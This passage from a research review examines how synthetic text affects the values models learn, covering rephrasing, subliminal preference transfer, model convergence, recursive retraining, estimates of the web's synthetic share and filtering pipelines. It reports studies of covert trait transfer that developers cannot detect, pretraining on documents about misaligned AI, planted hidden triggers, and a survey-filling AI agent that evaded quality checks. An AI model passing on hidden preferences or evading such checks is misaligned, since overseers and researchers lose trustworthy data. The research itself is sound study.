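These results are compatible with Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem that any fixed synthetic share leaves a permanent error, because the theorem assumes that the human training data follow the same rule as the test data. In these experiments, raw web pages differ from the cleaner test texts, so training on them alone also leaves an error, which rephrasing can reduce. Human text has no such disadvantage when the aim is to learn what its writers think.

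The 100 percent figure for mathematics and code has another explanation. The rewriting model was trained on better mathematics and code than the educational pages contained, and its rewrites included some of that knowledge. A rewriting model could add opinions in the same way. Neither study tested for this, since both measured how well models predict text. Kang and colleagues name the spread of a generator's biases as a risk outside their study.

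How much rephrasing matters for values depends on how often the rewriter keeps the author's judgment. Call this fraction s, and suppose that the rewriter otherwise substitutes a judgment of its own. The share of documents that carry a human judgment is then

h + (1−h) × s

When purely human text makes up a tenth of the corpus (h = 0.1), the share of judgments that are human is 0.91 if the rewriter keeps nine judgments in ten, 0.55 if it keeps half, and 0.1 if the synthetic text is written from scratch. So a corpus with very little purely human text could still contain mostly human judgments. Turning a personal story into a table or a tutorial might also remove the judgment altogether, which would leave fewer judgments to learn from without biasing those that remain.

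Rewrites did improve the prediction of informal human writing. Roberts and colleagues' model trained on 32 percent rewrites predicted 4chan posts better than the model trained on none (1.02 versus 1.16 bits per byte, where lower is better). However, the human training text consisted of educational pages, which contain little informal writing. Better prediction also doesn't show that a model has learned how common each opinion is, because most of the loss comes from vocabulary and grammar.

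### Preferences that pass through numbers

Text can pass on a preference without expressing it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it about its favourite animal.

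The effect can be large but is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 to 50 percent. The preference faded when the adapter was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 98 percent of answers under the prompt it was trained with, but in under 1 percent under a different prompt.

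Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect even without adapters, in a model with 160 million parameters. They also tested how similar the teacher and the student have to be. Their control students trained on numbers from a model with no special preference. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and the typical increase in probability in those cases.

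| Relation of student to teacher | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 percent | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 percent | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 percent | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18 percent | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14 percent | 2.5 points |

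Preferences can therefore pass between unrelated models, but the effect is usually small. The last column overstates the effect because it leaves out the students that did not beat every control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found weaker transfer between different models than within one model.

Reading the documents would not reveal such a preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Students still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in three versions of the small model, and 5 to 36 percent in four larger models from another family. So at least part of the signal lies in how often numbers appear across the whole dataset, which no single document can show.

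The transferred preference can also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that students often came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, sometimes more strongly than the favourite itself. A developer who checked only for the teacher's known biases could miss these preferences.

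If one family of models wrote most of a corpus, a new model from that family would be the most exposed to subliminal learning. A developer that trains each model on its predecessor's output comes close to this, but the new model usually starts from different weights, which weakens the effect. If many unrelated models wrote the corpus, their small effects would partly cancel unless the models shared a preference.

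These experiments are still far from training on a web corpus. The students were fine-tuned entirely on the teacher's output (h = 0), and the preferences were artificial and strong. The experiments do not show how much human text would dilute the effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises the possibility that models which write training data could pass on their values without their developers noticing. Ordinary prose may carry values better than numbers do, since a writer can hint at a view without stating it. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through prose, even though the researchers had filtered out explicit references to them.

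### Values from the base model

The reward models in the introduction, which favoured "Freedom" or "Love" depending on their base model, are an example with real values. Christian and colleagues measured the difference across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues class as a medium effect. An average of 2.3 of the ten highest-scoring words concerned achievement for the Llama models, and none did for the Gemma models.

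The base models' word probabilities already showed the same split before any preference training. In 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, Llama always leaned more towards "Freedom" relative to "Love" than Gemma did, and the gap tended to widen with size. The split can also persist after a great deal of human feedback. Two reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 preference comparisons still differed strikingly, although the training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

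Christian and colleagues compared models but did not train any on text written by Llama or Gemma. For a corpus to pass on the difference between the two, Llama's text would have to reflect it, and a new model would have to learn it from that text. The first condition is plausible because the difference appears in the probabilities from which a model chooses its words. A corpus written mainly by Llama might then overstate how much people value freedom compared with love, and a reward model pretrained on it would start with that bias.

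Experiments that change the pretraining text support the second step. Tice and colleagues measured misalignment as the share of test questions on which a model chose the harmful of two actions. Including documents about well-behaved AI in the training text cut this share from 45 to 9 percent, though they made up only about 1 percent of the text (h = 0.99 if the rest was human). Many of the documents described situations much like those in the test, with about 2,800 documents for each question. On other questions, for which they had written no documents, the share still fell from 40 to 6 percent.

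Documents about badly behaved AI had less effect. They raised the score from 45 to 51 percent on the matching questions and left it at 40 percent on the others. After every model had received the same further training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples scored 9 percent and the one without added documents scored 34 percent. Tice and colleagues also got most of the benefit when they added the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining.

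The overall human share can therefore be a poor guide to what a model learns about a particular subject. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining text, or some 46 billion tokens, as related to AI. By that measure, the 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents would be about a tenth of the text on AI. Their share of the text on the specific dilemmas in the test was probably much higher. On moral questions that people have discussed for centuries, machines would have to write far more to reach the same share. On new questions, or in languages with little text online, they could supply most of the discussion while the human share of the whole corpus stayed high. Some harmful effects, such as hidden triggers that an attacker plants in the training text, depend on the number of bad documents rather than their share.

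### Different models with similar answers

If models differed from people in unrelated ways, a corpus from many models would average out some of their biases. But Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often give similar answers even when a question has no correct one. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated a similarity score, where 1 means identical.

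When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues do not know why the models' answers are so similar, but they suggest shared data sources and contamination by synthetic text as possible reasons.

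Part of the similarity comes from the method. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, they found that 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study asked people to complete the same requests, so we don't know how much less varied the models' answers are than people's.

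Schaeffer and colleagues' count of the ideas themselves is easier to interpret. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared it to a river. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4 percent (some answers offered several images). Less common ideas still appeared, and prompting for variety produced more of them.

Suppose that machines wrote 80 percent of a collection of metaphors for time and that no person compared time to a river. The river would still appear in about 64 percent of the collection. A metaphor that 10 percent of people used and no machine did would appear in only 2 percent. On some questions, then, synthetic data come close to the worst case behind Horowitz and Manski's bounds, in which all the synthetic data favour the same answer.

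Jiang and colleagues also asked people to judge the models' answers, with 25 people making each judgment. Reward models and language models used as judges matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed. If used to select training text, these models would be least reliable on questions where the distribution of opinion matters most.

Similarity between models makes it easier for a learner to subtract the machine contribution, because an unsampled model causes less trouble if it writes and judges like the sampled ones. Convergence may vary by subject and over time. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measured the variety of factual claims in model output and found that newer models generally produced more variety than older ones. On topics about particular countries, however, the models reflected English-language writing more than writing in the local language.

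### Opinions over repeated retraining

The collapse theorems predict that rare views can vanish when models learn from earlier models' output. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested how this effect depends on the share of human-written text. Over 20 generations, they fine-tuned models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on posts from a growing pool. Each generation added 4,000 posts, some written by people and some by the latest model. Every generation started from a fresh copy of one of four base models, so only the pool carried information from one generation to the next.

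On a set of tweets, the variety and quality of the output hardly changed when people wrote 15 in 16 of the new posts. Both fell as the human-written share, h, dropped to 0.875 and 0.75. Lowering h below 0.5 made little further difference. Amin and colleagues' theory of averages predicts continued worsening there, so it does not describe this experiment well. On other datasets, posts from one Reddit collection lost both variety and quality, posts from another lost little, and for Wikipedia the largest losses came at intermediate values of h.

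Kovač and colleagues also studied political slant, using tweets by US senators. They mixed left-wing and right-wing tweets in five proportions and had a language model rate the slant of the output. Over the generations, extreme tweets from both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the share of moderately partisan tweets stayed about the same. The average slant moved towards the centre when the human tweets came entirely from one side. When the human tweets leaned moderately left, the output leaned further left, and when they leaned moderately right, the output also ended up on the left.

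This experiment comes closest to showing the loss of minority opinions that the theory predicts. The loss was not purely random, because chance alone would not explain why the output favoured neutral tweets or why a moderate lean to the right became a lean to the left. The base models' existing biases probably shifted the output. The change depended on both the content and the amount of human text, so a correction measured on one group's text could be wrong for another's.

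Gender stereotypes can also grow over repeated training. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 human biographies from 28 occupations. They had it write new biographies from the opening words of the originals, then trained it further on the new biographies. They repeated this for five rounds. The occupation gap in the table measures how differently the model recognizes the occupations of men and women in human biographies, and the social bias score comes from a separate test.

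| Round | Perplexity on the round's own text | MMLU score | Occupation gap | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 16.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 13.6 | 42.0 | 15.8 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 35.5 | 15.9 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 19.4 | 1.02 |

Perplexity is a form of the loss, so lower values normally mean a better model. Here it fell because each round's text was easier to predict, and a developer who watched only this figure would have thought the model was steadily improving. After one round, bias had risen while the score on MMLU's general questions was almost unchanged, which supports Proskurina and colleagues' claim that bias can grow before other damage shows. By the third round, general ability had also clearly declined. Another measure of stereotypes, the share of stereotyped sentences the model preferred, had no steady trend.

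*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reported a more reassuring result for a wider range of traits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait, such as cynicism about human nature or superstitious optimism, and then trained a series of new models, each on the output of the one before. A language model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points as amplification. When the output took the form of free-standing documents, as in pretraining, the trait usually persisted or faded, and it was amplified in only 12 of 270 trials. When the output took the form of chat answers, a trait could stay at about the same strength for at least 20 rounds, given enough data.

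Amplification was also sensitive to small changes. In one case, two more examples in the initial dataset of 24 turned a trait's rise into a decline. When a trait grew, the text usually became less coherent, and one optimistic model ended up repeating lucky emojis.

Roe and colleagues started every new model from the original weights, which lacked the trait, whereas the model in the table above continued from its previous state. Continued training may explain part of the difference, but Proskurina and colleagues also report growing bias in a version where each model started fresh. The type of trait also matters, because an artificial trait enters once and can fade, while a gender stereotype is already in the base model and can reinforce the stereotype in the text. The drift calculation in the theory of retraining assumes this kind of reinforcement in every round.

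Preference training amplified traits more reliably. Roe and colleagues taught models to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's, and kept the trained weights between rounds. Optimism and a mystical tone then rose over the rounds, in some runs to the top of the scale. When the team restarted from the original weights each round, the growth mostly disappeared. The setup that kept the weights resembles a chatbot whose developer keeps updating it on feedback from users who like its current style. More varied judges may help, since *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues from theory that selection by several different preferences can avoid the collapse that a single preference causes.

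### A direct test at h = 0.1

The mixing experiments include low human shares but measure how well models predict text. Tice and colleagues measured values after pretraining, but with a human share close to 1. The retraining experiments combine low human shares with measures of opinion or bias, but they used small fine-tuned models and did not test whether a model could recover what the human authors thought. No experiment has directly tested whether a learner can recover human values when the human share h is 0.1.

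Such a test would need human texts whose authors' judgments are recorded, such as accounts of disputes with verdicts. It would also need synthetic texts on the same disputes from models whose judgments differ from people's by a known amount. Researchers could then pretrain models at several values of h down to 0.1 and compare their answers with the recorded human distribution. At each value, they should also train a second model on the same human texts without the synthetic ones. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the synthetic text had misled the first model or there was too little human text to learn from.

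The mixture model predicts that, with the preferences in the introduction's example of A and B, a model that reproduces the corpus at h = 0.1 should choose A 45 percent of the time. If it chose A 60 percent of the time, it would be acting as if h were 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. Testing this prediction separately with rephrased text and with text generated from scratch would show how much human judgment survives rewriting. Giving some of the models a few hundred trusted human answers would show whether the theoretical corrections work on a real network.

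## Measurements of how much text and feedback is synthetic

Researchers would set h in an experiment like that, but on the real web they have to estimate it. Recent estimates of the synthetic share range from 10 percent to about 50 percent. These estimates conflict less than they seem to because the studies count different kinds of pages.

### About a quarter of crawlable pages

Visokay and colleagues made the most careful estimate, using 71 Common Crawl snapshots of the web from January 2019 to August 2026. They ranked the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain, and divided them into six tiers. They drew 20,000 domains across the tiers and a random set of pages from each domain. The top tier has only about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, so they took all of them. They weighted each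 kind of page by how common it is on the web. The sample had 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, a condition that about 58 percent of Common Crawl's captures meet.

They ran Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labeled human and machine texts, on every page. On pages with English text they also ran Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models. Both detectors make mistakes. Let s be a detector's sensitivity, the share of synthetic pages it catches, and f its false-positive rate, the share of human pages it wrongly flags. The share of all pages it flags is then

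flagged share = (1−h) × s + h × f

which rearranges to

1−h = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

The mixture model also applies when a detector's flag replaces a judgment. If a detector flags 28 percent of pages, catches 70 percent of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human ones, the synthetic share is (0.28 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or 35 percent. If it caught 90 percent of the synthetic pages instead, the share would be 27 percent.

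Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on pages from before 2022, when very little web text came from language models. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of the old English-only pages as machine-written, and 28.5 percent of the old pages that mixed English with another language. These flags were almost certainly errors, because Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector from the same company, flagged only 2 of the 20,100 old pages it checked. Without a correction, such errors would inflate estimates of synthetic text, especially for bilingual pages.

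Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a labeled sample of machine-written web pages. On benchmark texts, Open Pangram detected 72 percent of the English texts written entirely by a model and 94 percent of those written jointly by people and a model. In other languages it detected only 36 percent. The team's statistical model estimates the error rates together with the synthetic share, and the error rates can change once after 2021.

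| Pages in August 2026 | Synthetic share | Human share (h) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.6 percent | 0.76 |
| English only | 32.8 percent | 0.67 |
| No English | 17.0 percent | 0.83 |
| .com domains | 29.5 percent | 0.71 |
| .edu domains | 6.1 percent | 0.94 |
| .gov domains | 5.8 percent | 0.94 |
| Most central domains | 11.6 percent | 0.88 |
| Least central domains | 27.5 percent | 0.73 |

The least central domains belong mostly to small businesses, local organizations and private individuals. The two lowest tiers account for 79 percent of the growth since December 2021.

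The 95 percent interval for the overall figure runs from 22.9 to 24.4 percent, but the real uncertainty is larger. Other reasonable versions of the model gave 22.3 to 24.2 percent, and a version that kept the detectors' error rates fixed gave 27.7 percent, though it fitted the data much worse. The figure for pages without English, which ranged from 13 to 18 percent, is the least certain because only one detector scored those pages and it misses many machine-generated texts in other languages.

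Because models train on words, the synthetic share of words matters more than the synthetic share of pages. Among pages with at least 300 words, 30 percent were synthetic, against 15 percent of those with fewer than 150. Long pages hold most of the web's words, so the share of words on synthetic pages is probably closer to 30 percent than to 24. People wrote some of those words, because a page counts as synthetic even if a model only edited it.

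The estimate does not cover pages behind a login, most large social media platforms, or short standalone posts and reviews. People express many of their opinions there, so h for everyday judgments could be higher or lower than these figures.

### Why other studies report 10, 35 and 50 percent

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. They sampled 10,000 random pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Visokay and colleagues used the same open detector and estimated 33 percent for English-only pages a month later.

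Most of the gap between 33 and 10 percent arises because the two studies counted different pages. Bestvater and colleagues included pages with little text, which Visokay and colleagues excluded. If none of the excluded pages contained machine text, adding them back would lower the 33 percent to about 19. Bestvater and colleagues also scored all the text on a page, whereas Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other standard elements. Visokay and colleagues calculate that without this step their detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English captures. That whole range is above 10 percent, so a few points remain unexplained, although they write that the range brackets the 10 percent.

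A stricter threshold is a likely reason for the rest. The Pew Research Center, which published the 10 percent figure, reports that the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent in the other study. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more machine text, and Pew did not correct the 10 percent figure for either error.

The same study found signs of AI authorship on 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and they are not a random subset. If dated pages were typical, the two figures would imply that only about a quarter of the English web is newer than ChatGPT. If more than a quarter is newer, undated new pages must contain less machine text than dated new pages.

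Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35 percent of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The 35 percent from Pew is an average over almost four years of publication, including months when few people used chatbots, so the match between the two numbers is partly a coincidence.

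The highest figure comes from the marketing agency Graphite. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* examined 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl and found that 49.9 percent of those published in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily AI-generated. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated only if detectors attributed most of it to AI. This definition is narrower than those in the other studies, but the result is higher because Graphite excluded pages that aren't articles, such as shop and contact pages, and kept only pages with at least 100 words and a publication date.

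| Study | What it counts | Correction for detector error | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 | Both kinds of error | 33 percent |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | None | 10 percent |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | None | 35 percent |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | None | 35 percent |
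| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | None; average of three detectors | 50 percent |

The studies are also less independent than they look, because all of them used a detector from Pangram. Visokay and colleagues' second detector, Binoculars, added little support, since it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in recent snapshots. Graphite also used two detectors from other companies, and they showed a similar trend. All three of its detectors missed fewer than 2 percent of test articles on average, but those articles were model output that no human had edited. Dolezal and colleagues report perfect accuracy for their detector above 50 words, but they tested only 20 human and 20 machine texts in each length band.

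### When machines might pass one half

Between January 2025 and August 2026, the synthetic share grew by 8.1 percentage points a year for all pages, reaching 23.6%, and by 10.8 points a year for English-only pages, reaching 32.8%. At those rates, the English-only share would reach 50% in early 2028, after (50 − 32.8)/10.8 = 1.6 years, and the share for all pages would reach 50% in late 2029, after (50 − 23.6)/8.1 = 3.3 years.

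This arithmetic is not a forecast, because the rates are not stable. Overall growth was only 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025. The synthetic share may also have a ceiling. In Graphite's series, the machine-written share of new articles reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two, but it has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. If machines write half of all new pages, the synthetic share of the whole web can approach one half but not exceed it, unless human pages disappear faster than machine pages.

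Graphite's plateau is hard to reconcile with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues found over the same period. If the synthetic share of new text is constant, the synthetic share of all text should grow more slowly as it approaches that level. The discrepancy may arise because AI use spread later to pages other than articles, such as those of small businesses, or because the detectors' error rates kept changing. When Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift freely in a small pilot, the estimated synthetic share fell towards the end of the series and finished between 9 and 22 percent. They judged that this version could not distinguish a rise in machine text from a rise in false positives.

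Earlier extrapolations have been inaccurate. In 2022, the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

### More positive and less varied

The effect of synthetic text on learned values depends on how it differs from human text. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted sites had an average positive sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other sites. If the human share h were 0.76, the average for the mixture would be 0.76 × 0.34 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.43, and at h = 0.5 it would be 0.52. A model that treated the mixture as human opinion would tend to overestimate how favourably people view things.

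Sentiment is only a rough measure of approval, and the sites that use AI may include more advertising, which is positive whoever writes it. News allows a fairer comparison because the subject can be held constant. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compared human articles with articles by GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models on the same topics and dates. Articles from all three model families were more positive than the human ones, by 0.09 to 0.21 standard deviations. This difference is smaller than the one between websites but in the same direction.

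Machine text was also less varied on the web. Dolezal and colleagues compared the meaning of sites in each month's sample and found that the average similarity between synthetic sites was 33 percent higher than between human ones. This fits the experiments on open-ended requests, in which different models gave similar responses. However, the news study reports that machine imitation can increase the variety of meaning.

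Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether months with more machine text had more factual errors or a more uniform style, and found no significant evidence of either. The monthly correlations for sentiment and similarity were significant, but they add little to the direct comparison between sites, because anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with machine text.

Punctuation and phrasing have changed too. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as common in 2026 as in 2023, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" were nearly three times as common. These habits carry little information about values, but they could serve as markers for estimating h.

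### Machine answers in surveys and crowd work

Surveys and paid annotation are the main sources of trusted samples, so synthetic responses there do more damage than synthetic text on the web. The share of synthetic responses depends most on where researchers recruit participants.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two recruitment platforms in the summer of 2025. They recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted to using a model. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8 percent) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84 percent) on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some of them worked together.

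These samples are small, and the method can't distinguish an invented answer from one that a model only polished. It also misses anyone who retyped a model's answer. But sampling error can't explain a gap this wide. Two further Prolific surveys produced only one more suspected case among 100 people, and none among the 50 whom Xu and Malkin had asked not to use AI.

When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 respondents suspected of using a model named a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153. The suspected users were also more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules on data. A researcher who pooled the answers would therefore underestimate how much people value privacy. Xu and Malkin point out that careless clicking could explain the multiple-choice answers as well as a model's preferences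 could.

Larger studies of Prolific also point to low rates. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to their 712,930 submissions since December 2022. It found that AI-assisted submissions were rare, but that researchers routinely approved them. The histories cover only ChatGPT and only workers willing to share them, but they are better evidence than asking workers directly. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a pilot survey on Prolific, 73 percent of respondents reported no AI use and the rest reported only minor language revisions. In Xu and Malkin's Prolific surveys, everyone denied using a model, including the people whose pasting suggested they had used one.

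Researchers often don't know how much their respondents relied on language models. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers said they had seen answers written by a model. Researchers with more than five years of experience reported such answers more often than those with one or two, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed them.

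Another worry is software that completes whole surveys without a person. Sean Westwood built such an agent and reported in 2025 that it evaded a wide range of quality checks. According to the abstract in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that this overstates the threat and conflates distinct risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two Prolific employees also co-wrote a separate, reassuring study, though an outside researcher called the work rigorous.

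AI agents' abilities don't show how many are in use. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17 percent of AI agents could pass. Even if every person passed, agents could make up at most 2.4 percent (0.02/0.83) of those respondents. This bound assumes that agents on the platform are no better at the check than those in the test. It also doesn't count people who watch the video themselves and then paste in a chatbot's answers.

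### Data that developers make on purpose

Developers may not want the synthetic text that comes from the web and crowd work, but they also add some on purpose, such as most of the demonstrations in Tülu 3. Open preference datasets vary more. UltraFeedback's preferences are AI-generated, so its h is 0. For HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, h is 1 if the annotators did the work themselves, which is a safer assumption for HH-RLHF because it predates ChatGPT.

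The latest snapshot has a higher synthetic share than a typical pretraining corpus, because developers usually combine snapshots from many years. Judging by the growth rates of Visokay and colleagues, a corpus drawn equally from 2019 to August 2026 would be about 6 percent synthetic. Developers can add far more synthetic text deliberately. If machine rewrites made up 32 percent of a corpus, the proportion that worked best for Roberts and colleagues, and the rest came from recent English-only pages, of which 67 percent are human, the human share would be 0.68 × 0.67 = 0.46. Machines would have written or edited the other 54 percent.

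### Where people are already the minority

If at most a share L of the data is synthetic, then under Horowitz and Manski's bounds for contaminated sampling, a view expressed in more than (1+L)/2 of all the data must also be the majority view in the human part. The table uses each estimate of the synthetic share as L, so any error in an estimate carries over to the last column.

| Source | Synthetic share | Human share (h) | Observed majority needed |
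|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on .gov and .edu domains | 6 percent | 0.94 | 53 percent |
| Open-ended survey on Prolific, 2025 | 8 percent | 0.92 | 54 percent |
| All crawlable pages | 24 percent | 0.76 | 62 percent |
| English-only pages | 33 percent | 0.67 | 66 percent |
| New English articles | 50 percent | 0.50 | 75 percent |
| The same survey on Mechanical Turk | 84 percent | 0.16 | 92 percent |
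| UltraFeedback preferences | 100 percent | 0 | None is enough |

Synthetic data already makes up most of open demonstration datasets, preference datasets labeled by models, and the responses to at least one survey on Mechanical Turk. New English articles are split almost evenly between synthetic and human-written. People wrote most of the crawlable web, including its English-language part, and still give most of the answers on the better survey platforms.

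These figures are averages over all subjects. None of the four web studies measured h separately for pages that discuss a particular moral or political question, which is the share a learner would need to know. The synthetic share of text differs widely between a government site and a roofing company's blog, but people don't usually argue about right and wrong on either.

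## What web-scale filtering removes and keeps

Developers filter out most of the crawled web before training. The share of human-written text in a training corpus can therefore be higher or lower than on the web, depending on what the filters select for.

### From crawl to corpus

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, documented how they built FineWeb, an English dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, out of 96 Common Crawl snapshots:

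1. A program extracts the main text of each page and drops menus and other repeated elements.
2. A blocklist removes adult sites, and a language classifier keeps only pages that it scores at 0.65 or higher for English.
3. Simple rules remove pages with signs of poor text, such as heavy repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remain.
4. A deduplication program compares pages by their five-word sequences and keeps one page at random from each group of near copies. About 20 trillion tokens remain.
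5. Further rules remove pages in which, for example, many lines are duplicates or few lines end with punctuation. This leaves 15 trillion tokens.

None of these steps uses information about who wrote a page. Penedo and colleagues chose them by training small models on different versions of the data and comparing the models' scores on tests of common sense and school knowledge.

Deduplication changes how often each opinion appears. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all crawl snapshots at once. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the data that remained was worse than the nine tenths they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords, so they switched to removing duplicates only within each snapshot. As a result, a page that stays online for years can enter the dataset many times, while a column that a hundred newspapers print in the same month may count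 only once. Even without synthetic text, the frequency of a view in such a corpus doesn't measure the share of people who hold it.

Many recent pipelines add a quality classifier. To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a small model to imitate these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3, which removed 92 percent of the text.

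The classifier used to filter DCLM-Baseline, another widely used web dataset, learned from examples instead of ratings. According to *DataComp-LM* (2024), it was trained on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples were highly rated answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as a synthetic collection of instructions and answers.

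Newer pipelines still work in much the same way:

- *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose training data is about 80 percent web text. Its developers relied on the filters of DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu instead of building their own.
- Dolma 3, the dataset behind recent OLMo models, uses rules, a language check and a quality classifier whose threshold depends on a page's topic, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) explains.
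- *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DCLM's classifier with a second one that learned from synthetic text and from pages a language model had rated.
- The classifier in *MiniCPM4* (2025) learned partly from textbook-style passages that a language model wrote.
- For an Arabic corpus, *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) had a Qwen model rate 100,000 pages.
- *TBDFiltering* (2026) proposes a more economical way to choose pages, but still relies on a language model's quality ratings and uses FineWeb-Edu's instructions to obtain them.

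### What a quality score rewards

A classifier that learns to separate reference examples from ordinary web pages ranks a page x by the ratio

P_reference(x) / P_web(x)

A filter can give a page a high score because the page resembles the reference examples or because it is unlike the rest of the web. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such filters in effect favour the part of the reference set that is least like ordinary web text.

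Positive-unlabelled learners use almost the same ratio as DCLM's filter, but for the opposite purpose. They score a page as more human the less it resembles a sample of machine text, while DCLM's filter keeps the pages that most resemble a reference set that is half machine-written. People wrote the other half, and both halves consist mainly of explanations and answers, so the filter does not simply select for machine text, but nothing in its training favours human-written pages either.

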